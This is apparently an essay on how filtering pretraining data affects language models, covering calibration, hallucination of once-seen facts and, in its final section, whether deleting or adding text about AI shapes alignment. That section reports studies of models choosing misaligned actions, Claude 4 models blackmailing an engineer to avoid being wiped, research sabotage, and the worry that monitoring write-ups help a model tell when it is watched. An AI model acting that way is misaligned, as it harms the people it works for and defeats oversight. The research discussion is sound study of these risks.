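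Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them, is hard to recognise from single messages. Compliments, gifts and shared secrets are common in harmless relationships, and they reveal grooming only through how they fit together over time. A model can't detect this pattern by noticing unfamiliar words, and a filter that looks for explicit language will miss much of it. Survivors' memoirs and child-protection guidance describe the whole sequence and explain what it means. A model could probably learn the warning signs from these without reading any abuser's messages. Developers have strong reasons to exclude those messages anyway, for the victims' sake. The greater risk is that a filter for sexual content will also remove the memoirs and guidance.

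Besides learning the techniques of propaganda, a model may absorb its claims, as Llama 2 did when Waight and colleagues trained it on scripted Chinese news. Deleting propaganda prevents this but leaves the model with fewer examples to recognise it by. Histories that quote and analyse propaganda can supply some, though a historian's selection will be much smaller and may favour the crudest cases. Labelling suits propaganda better than fraud guides, because a model can learn from a labelled text what a government said without treating it as true, while the instructions in a fraud guide still work when they are labelled as criminal.

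## Calibration

A model trained on filtered data could still be reliable if it were unsure about the facts it didn't learn. The usual standard for this is calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives to claims match how often those claims are true. A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated.

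Of the original 1,000 texts about investment offers, 300 describe fraud. One forecaster gives every text a 30% chance of describing fraud, and another gives every text 8.3%, the share in the filtered corpus. The table shows both forecasters' scores on three common measures, where lower is better.

| Measure | How to compute it | Forecast of 30% | Forecast of 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Group forecasts of similar probability, take the gap between forecast and outcome in each group, and average the gaps by group size | 0 | 0.217 |
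| Brier score | Average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0) | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Log loss | Average −ln(probability given to what happened) | 0.611 | 0.808 |

Only the first measure isolates calibration. The other two also depend on whether the forecaster can tell which texts describe fraud. The forecaster that gives 30% can't, so it still scores 0.210 and 0.611 on them, while one that could would score 0 on all three. Forecasting 8.3% instead adds an error of about 22 percentage points and a log loss of about 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The extra log loss means that the forecaster gives the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower on average.

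### Text, the world and one's own ignorance

A language model's probabilities can be calibrated on the kind of text it trained on without being calibrated on questions about the world. Pretraining directly encourages only the first kind of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why that calibration can extend from single tokens to whole answers. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability elsewhere would lower its training penalty. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer.

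Researchers measured calibration by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been through pretraining were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, broke the calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* notes that earlier evidence for this kind of calibration covers only short, single-step answers, so it may not extend to long explanations.

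The explanation also assumes that the subject of each test makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining data, which isn't true of a removed subject. The training penalty can't correct a model's overconfidence about something that never comes up in training. The theory therefore doesn't predict good calibration on a removed subject, though the model might still generalise well from other subjects.

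A model's probabilities may not be meant as estimates of how often things happen. *Express Your Doubts* gives the example of a coin that usually lands heads. A model trained to give correct answers should always predict heads, because that makes it right most often. It then gives heads a probability of 100%, even though the coin sometimes lands tails. The paper recommends asking the model to state the rate instead. But the rate a model states can differ from how it behaves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure correctly, but generate flips using probabilities that don't match it.

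A model can be calibrated without recognizing that it doesn't know the answer. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of 365 dates the same probability, which would be perfectly calibrated. If it then picked a date and stated it as fact, it would be wrong 364 times out of 365. To avoid this, the model has to use its uncertainty to decide whether to answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about stated confidence: a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

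Current models differ widely in how well they judge their own answers. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right only 5% of the time. So developers can apparently get useful confidence estimates from a post-trained model, even if post-training disturbs its underlying probabilities.

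### Calibrated on the filtered corpus

If a model is perfectly calibrated on filtered text, fraud follows in 8.3% of the surviving texts where the model gives it a probability of 8.3%. By the odds rule, this rate matches the rate in the original collection only if the filter kept fraud texts and other texts at the same rate. Here the filter removed a larger share of the fraud texts, so the model underestimates fraud whether or not a text promises guaranteed returns. More training on the filtered corpus only brings the model closer to the wrong figures, and a test drawn from the same corpus will show no calibration error.

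This proves that the model is wrong in each context where the filter depended on the outcome, but a calibration score may not reveal the error, because such scores compare averages. Suppose the model gives each of 100 investment offers an 8.3% chance of being fraudulent, and 30 of them are. Suppose it also gives 8.3% to 260 statements about some other crime, all of them false. In the combined test, 30 of 360 cases are true, or 8.3%, so the model would look perfectly calibrated even though it underestimates one crime and overestimates the other.

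Errors on one subject can also be hard to see in a large test's overall score. If 20 of 1,000 questions concern investment fraud and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, a gap of 22 points on those 20 adds at most 0.44 points to the overall calibration error, which few developers would investigate. To find the damage, a developer has to score each subject separately, including those the filter targeted.

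Breaking calibration results down by dataset seems to matter even when no training data has been filtered out. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for false or unsupported statements. The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model for only 15%. A single calibration score for a model may therefore mostly reflect what was in the test.

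All of this measures calibration against the original collection. If people over-report fraud, the filter could partly correct that error and make the model better calibrated to the world, but only outside statistics could confirm this.

### False statements and facts seen once

Calibration on text can itself cause false statements. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule or pattern would let a reader work out, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal training data, in which every statement is true and each document contains at most one fact. Their result is roughly

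share of generated statements that are false ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration

where the once-seen share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. A few further terms are negligible when the corpus is large and false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 reports of people's lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about half of new reports will describe lunches missing from the corpus. A calibrated model therefore puts about half of its probability on such lunches. The corpus doesn't show which of them took place, and nearly all the possible ones didn't, so about half of the lunches the model generates will be invented.

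The once-seen facts indicate how much the corpus has missed; they aren't themselves the false statements. A model that only repeated lunches from its corpus would make no false statements, but it would be badly calibrated because it would give no probability to half of what people go on to report.

Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear several times, or about facts that follow from rules, such as sums. They also show that the limit applies separately to each type of fact. A filter could therefore raise the minimum rate of false statements about one subject while hardly changing the model's overall rate.

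This result covers only text that a model writes without a prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it to questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also prove that a calibrated model could in principle keep its errors close to that minimum.

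They argue more broadly that writing true statements is at least as hard as telling true ones from false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. Apart from some correction terms, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice this classifier's error rate. Besides facts seen only once, causes of errors include models poorly suited to the task, mistakes in the training data, and questions unlike anything in it. Removing a subject from the training data could add errors of this last kind.

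Kalai and colleagues say false statements aren't inevitable. A system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know", though it would not be calibrated as they define it. They argue that false statements persist after post-training partly because exams give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing always improves a model's expected score. They suggest that exam instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

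In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models generate more false statements when more of their training facts appear only once. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 true statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. It didn't reach 100% because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the theoretical minimum rate of false statements.

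In experiments that included language models fine-tuned on biographies, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%. The repetition worked by making the models overconfident about the repeated examples. Removing duplicates, as most developers do, could have the opposite effect, because a fact that appeared on ten copies of a page would then appear only once.

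### When a filter leaves a little behind

Suppose a corpus mentions each of 100 facts ten times, and a filter keeps 10% of the mentions at random. The chance that a fact loses all ten mentions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one mention remains is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The table gives the expected results for other retention rates.

| Mentions kept | Facts never seen | Facts seen once | Once-seen facts per 100 surviving mentions |
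|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Under 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 11 | 27 | 13 |
| 10% | 35 | 39 | 39 |
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91 |
| None | 100 | 0 | – |

If the subject is a small part of a large corpus, the number of facts about it that appear only once indicates how many false statements a calibrated model would make about it in all its unprompted writing. This number peaks when the filter keeps 10% of the mentions, which leaves one per fact on average. If the filter keeps fewer, the model mentions the subject less often, but a growing share of what it writes about the subject is false. If the filter removes every mention, nothing in the training data leads the model to mention the subject.

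A model may therefore invent more about a subject with thin coverage than about one that is totally absent. This prediction from the theory rests on some strong assumptions. Real filters don't delete mentions at random, and a model can work out many scientific facts from others. The prediction is also about what a model writes unprompted. The 2025 theorem covers questions, but it assumes that they resemble the training data, and questions about a removed subject don't. When a user asks about such a subject, the answer depends more on whether the model registers it as unfamiliar.

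### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The features for known and unknown names that *Do I Know This Entity?* found in Gemma 2 also affect what the model does. When researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model, it declined nearly every question about unknown names and could even decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

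The researchers had found these features in the model before chat training, which seems to have reused an existing signal to control when the model declines to answer. A filter could therefore affect that signal by changing which names appear in the pretraining data. In a test that resembles a deletion, the researchers used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were more active on these titles and the "known" features were less active, though some of the titles may have appeared in the data anyway.

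Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit in the model leads it to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name suppresses this circuit, so the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the name can still suppress the circuit, and the model then makes up an answer.

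A filter could easily leave a model familiar with a name but not with the facts about it. EleutherAI's strict filter, for example, kept documents that contained only one of its listed terms. Such a filter could remove every article about a virus but keep news stories and lists that mention it in passing. A more thorough filter would remove those mentions too, leaving the name unfamiliar.

A model can recognize a name but know little about what it refers to. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters with famous, obscure and invented names. Measures of the models' internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly at every size, and from obscure real ones too. But when asked about 42 famous athletes, the smallest model was right every time about none of them, and the largest about only 19. This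 standard was strict, and some answers failed it because a length limit cut them off. Under a more lenient standard, the numbers were 6 and 33.

The signal also hardly affected the answers. The models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, and declined only twice. Unfamiliarity therefore keeps a model from making up facts only if post-training has taught it to act on the signal. Without that post-training, a model might make up facts as readily about a subject missing from its training data as about one thinly covered there. The fluent but wrong answers that models gave to health questions after medical text had been filtered out suggest the same.

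Other evidence complicates the idea that fame leads to invention. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models answered questions about scientists. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of cases, and every model made fewer errors on these. The paper attributes errors to particular associations, such as between a person and an award, rather than to fame. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models compared pairs of names and almost never chose a fictional name over one they knew. When the unknown name was the more famous of the two, they more often declined to choose, but they rarely claimed to know it. At least when asked directly, these models could often tell that they did not know a famous name.

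*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models gave high confidence to wrong answers that were more popular than the right ones. Correcting for popularity reduced the expected calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. The correction used outside figures, including Wikipedia counts, to estimate how often the models had seen each subject in training. Filtering would make these estimates less reliable, since a filtered model may have read almost nothing about a subject that is still prominent on Wikipedia.

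### A test with filtered and unfiltered models

No published study appears to compare the calibration of two language models that differ only in how their pretraining data was filtered. EleutherAI's released models and training data would make such a comparison possible.

The simplest test of calibration would reuse the fill-in biology exam on which the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing among four answers. Researchers would rescale the probabilities the model gives the four answers so that they add up to 100%, then average the highest one across all questions. If that average were about 25%, the model's confidence would have fallen along with its knowledge. If it were 45%, the model would be overconfident by about 20 points. Repeating the test on the unfiltered model and with exams in other subjects would show how much of the gap came from the filter.

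A second test would check the argument about frequencies. Researchers could give both models the openings of new, unfiltered web pages and count how often the continuations contain enough listed terms for the strict filter to delete them. The unfiltered model's rate should be close to that of the real pages, and the filtered model's rate should be far lower. If the filtered model's rate were also close, it would have made up for the missing text by generalising from other text, and the argument would be a poor description of real networks.

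Testing the prediction about thin coverage would take more work:

1. Count how often each of several thousand facts about the removed subject appears in the filtered corpus, and group the facts by whether they appear never, once, a few times or often. Record separately how often the names involved appear.
2. Give the filtered and unfiltered models the same short post-training, which teaches them to answer questions and to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Use only other subjects for this, so that the models don't learn to decline the removed one by name.
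3. Ask both models about every fact, state a penalty for wrong answers, and record the share of questions that each model answers wrongly instead of declining.

The comparison needs the unfiltered model's results because rarely mentioned facts may be harder to begin with. If the prediction is right, filtering should increase wrong answers most for facts that now appear only once or a few times, especially where the name is still common. The increase should be smaller for facts whose names have disappeared too. The results would count against the prediction if wrong answers increased most for facts that had disappeared completely, if the amount of remaining coverage made no difference, or if the filtered model declined to answer whenever it lacked the fact, however familiar the name.

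One filter gives limited control over coverage, because the facts that survive it differ from those it removes. A series of models trained with different filters would give more control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, so the same medical facts became gradually rarer. They measured how well these models predicted text, but researchers could use the same design to measure invention. Deleting mentions at random, as in the table, would control coverage even better. Researchers could then check whether invention in unprompted writing peaks when about one mention of each fact survives, and whether answers to direct questions follow the same pattern.

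## Text about AI and the model's picture of itself

Developers might delete some text about AI, such as novels in which computers turn on their makers, forecasts that powerful systems will deceive people, and research on how current ones misbehave. Unlike text about fraud or virology, this text describes a part that developers later ask the model to play. An assistant often starts from an instruction such as "You are an AI assistant", and a model trained to continue text has to fill in that character from the text about AIs in its training data. If most of those AIs lie and resist being switched off, the most likely continuation may be one in which the assistant lies too.

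The researcher Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2025) argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that this could already be happening. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for example by deceiving them. One reply to the essay quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports that an early version sometimes repeated details, including the name of a fictional chicken company, from scenarios invented for Anthropic's research on deceptive AI.

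Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic persona pretraining*, describe a broader theory, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training selects one and refines it. If so, deleting text about AI changes which characters are available for post-training to select.

### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their unfiltered model started from one that EleutherAI had trained for its biology experiment. For the filtered model, they deleted 9.3% of the data in the main stage of pretraining and 7.9% in the last stage, called midtraining, and repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.

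The filter used a word list. It deleted any document that mentioned a term such as Skynet, OpenAI or "transformer" even once, so it presumably also removed pages about electrical transformers. It also deleted documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a negative word such as "dangerous" or "kills". Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives to try to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. One deleted podcast transcript mostly advertised a networking course, though a guest also speculated about genocidal conflict with another intelligent species. Because the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not, the experiment tests the effect of training a model on very little text about AI, rather than the effect of removing only negative portrayals.

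Two other models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in one set of documents, and in the other they considered behaving badly but decided against it.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The last column gives results when the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

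| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus AIs behaving well | 4% | 16% | 7% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%. The unfiltered model therefore showed little preference between the aligned and misaligned actions, and training on more text about AI villains barely changed this, while the filtered model favoured the aligned action. The question format may explain part of this difference. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one answer position, and because every question appeared in both orders, this bias pulls its score towards 50%. But to explain the whole gap, position would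 have had to decide nearly three-quarters of the unfiltered model's answers, which is more than the reported biases suggest.

Filtering seemed to do harm on a personality test, where the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think its answers moved closer to chance because it had learned little about how an AI should answer. The same gap apparently moved its answers away from chance on the scenarios, perhaps because a model with no AI characters to draw on imitates decent people instead.

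Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones, but the good examples closely matched the test. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 questions. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. On the textbook questions, the good examples still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while filtering cut them to 22%. The extra bad examples had no effect on these questions. Stories in which an AI was just a good companion, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, helped far less. The researchers acknowledge that their other documents may have done so well mainly because they were similar to the test.

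Post-training shrank the benefit of deletion from 14 points to four without a system prompt and six with one. It also left the model trained on extra text about villains less misaligned than the unfiltered model. This resembles the experiment in which training on 4chan posts made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. But when the bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

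Filtering didn't make good behaviour more durable either. When the researchers trained their models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all the models became broadly misaligned. The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported that filtered models stayed aligned through harmless further training while unfiltered ones relapsed. The team withdrew this claim after a larger test, saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

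Minder and colleagues also found little benefit from deletion, though they deleted harmful text in general rather than text about AI. Removing about 5% of the corpus didn't make their 1.7-billion-parameter models clearly harder to attack. Adding short moral reflections to 10% of the documents cut the average success rate of attacks by 63%, to 1.7%. The researchers added error bars after readers asked about them, and conceded that some of the differences between methods were within the uncertainty.

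### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a partial replication with a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained the model on about 230,000 of the documents released by Tice and colleagues, which show AIs behaving either well or badly. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, leaving out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the effect.

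On the original questions, the results were in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs did about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three versions didn't differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may matter more than how the AIs in the text behave. It used only 340 million tokens of these documents, and using more might have had a larger effect. But Tice and colleagues got very large effects in their small model from 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining, so the amount of text probably doesn't fully explain the smaller gaps.

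Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a scenario in which Claude reads company emails and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him. Kutasov and colleagues believe this happened because the models' safety training had consisted mostly of chat, so when they faced an unfamiliar kind of task, they treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what they expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is consistent with this explanation.

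They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. The constitution, published as *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large enough set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

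Anthropic added all of this text and deleted none. Any science fiction in the models' training data stayed there, so the experiment shows that a developer can outweigh a model's expectations about AI without removing their source. It can't show whether removal would also have worked, or that fiction was the source. In another method, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the AI advised people about their ethical dilemmas. This cut misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three scenarios, though the AI didn't face the dilemmas itself in those conversations.

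### The dispute over deletion

The most direct reason to delete text about dangerous AI is that a model would have fewer bad examples to imitate. TurnTrout wants developers to test whether this effect is real and, if it is, to act quickly, with deletion as one option among several. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* responds to the objection that such writing is too valuable to lose. It argues that the writing is a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and that developers already discard good text for weaker reasons. It also suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong research to mislead a misaligned AI. There is reason to doubt that this would work, because falsified biology papers tended to raise scores on EleutherAI's tests.

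A second reason to remove text about AI is that research papers explain how developers test and monitor their models. Tice and colleagues prefer adding good examples, but they think deletion may still be useful here, because detailed accounts of how researchers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model work out when it is being watched. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author, raises a similar concern about future models learning from detailed post-mortems of AI incidents, but is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model.

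This second reason seems stronger than the first. EleutherAI's filter worked well against precise facts, and the workings of a particular monitoring system are precise facts. But a tendency to deceive has many sources besides robots in fiction. In a reply to TurnTrout's essay, Bronson Schoen discusses an analysis of which training texts most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to keep functioning. The top result was a story about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. A filter for AI villains would remove the first story but keep the second, from which a model can also learn that characters want to survive.

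Opponents of deletion say it would leave models lacking knowledge where people need their help. The commenter Raemon wants to use slightly superhuman AI to make much stronger AI safe, and doesn't see how that could work without information about how AI goes wrong. Raemon also expects a sufficiently capable system to rediscover deception. TurnTrout replies that this misses the point, because the aim is to avoid making deception part of the model's character, not to prevent it from learning that deception exists. This reply addresses rediscovery better than it addresses the needs of safety research. A model trained on almost no text about AI risk would also be a poor adviser to a legislator writing a law about it, and might dismiss real dangers because its training data rarely mentioned them.

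The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, doubts that the effect is large enough to matter. The group, which writes forecasts of AI going badly, argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than web text does, since Claude behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which models cheated more after reading fake documents that said Claude cheats on its tasks, but post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the increase. The blackmail results weaken this argument, because they suggest that a model can fall back on what it read in situations that post-training didn't cover. If the problem proves serious, the AI Futures Project says, developers should clean their data rather than ask people to stop writing. TurnTrout also opposes self-censorship.

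Another objection is that a model may discover that its developers altered its training data. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) is mainly about invented good examples, but it also mentions "holes" in the data. It compares the model to a child who rebels on discovering that their parents hid the world's dangers. A model that noticed both the missing and the invented text might identify with that child and come to distrust its makers. The post calls this speculative and recommends honest datasets.

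Replies to the post point out that there is no evidence of such resentment, and that a model has no obvious reason to expect its data to follow any natural standard, since cost and availability shape every corpus. A model may also have no way to tell a deliberate gap from an accidental one, as earlier sections found. One reply compares withholding such text to not telling a child about the world's horrors until adulthood, which for a model could mean late in midtraining. Another, which the post's author supports, recommends telling the model which documents are synthetic and why they are there. Developers could do the same for deletions, although describing the deleted text would bring back part of the subject.

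O'Brien now describes the gain from deletion as modest, says deletion wasn't a central recommendation of the study, and is unsure whether self-fulfilling misalignment is the most important risk. O'Brien's group has since tried a method that keeps the text in the training data. It trained Nemotron 120B, an open-weight model, on documents saying that AIs can be misaligned in a special mode, indicated by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. The group reports that this can confine misalignment to that mode. Like labelling or rewriting harmful text, this method lets a model learn about bad behaviour without treating that behaviour as the norm.

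### Which frequency the model should learn

Fiction writers have good reason to overstate how often AI turns on people, just as people write about plane crashes more than safe landings. But nobody in this dispute has measured how much they do. Tice and colleagues found few natural accounts of aligned AI when labelling documents, but most of those documents were pages with science-fiction terms or writing about AI safety. The AI Futures Project says there are thousands of stories about good AIs as well as bad ones.

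The true rate is also harder to define than the murder rate. In Anthropic's scenario, one experimental model chose blackmail 65% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test. Most real conversations give a model no opportunity for blackmail, so a rate per conversation would be far lower than 65% even for the first model. Developers have the records to estimate such rates for their own products, but they also have a stake in the result. The good conduct of current models neither confirms nor refutes forecasts about future systems, so deleting those forecasts as exaggerations would treat predictions as false news reports.

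If the self-fulfilling effect is real, the rate at which a model misbehaves also depends on its training corpus. Suppose a model's misbehavior rate in tempting situations is 10% plus half the rate at which AIs misbehave in its corpus. If AIs in the corpus misbehave 60% of the time, the model misbehaves 40% of the time. If the developer changed the next corpus to match that 40%, the next model would misbehave 30% of the time, and the corpus would be wrong again. The two rates match only at 20%. If better post-training cut the fixed part from 10% to 2%, they would match at 4%. Developers therefore can't just look up the correct rate, because their own training helps determine it.

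They can, however, separate what a model believes about AIs from how it behaves as one. A novelist can know how con artists work without becoming one, and a model could give an accurate account of AI risk while acting honestly. Removing text about AI from the training data makes it harder for the model to give that account. Adding examples of AIs behaving well can also make the account less accurate if the examples look like real reports. Some of the documents that Tice and colleagues added were written as news articles and research papers about events that never happened, and the tests they report don't measure what the models then believed about real AI systems. Anthropic's stories were clearly fictional and still reduced misbehaviour, so a developer may not need to present invented good conduct as fact.
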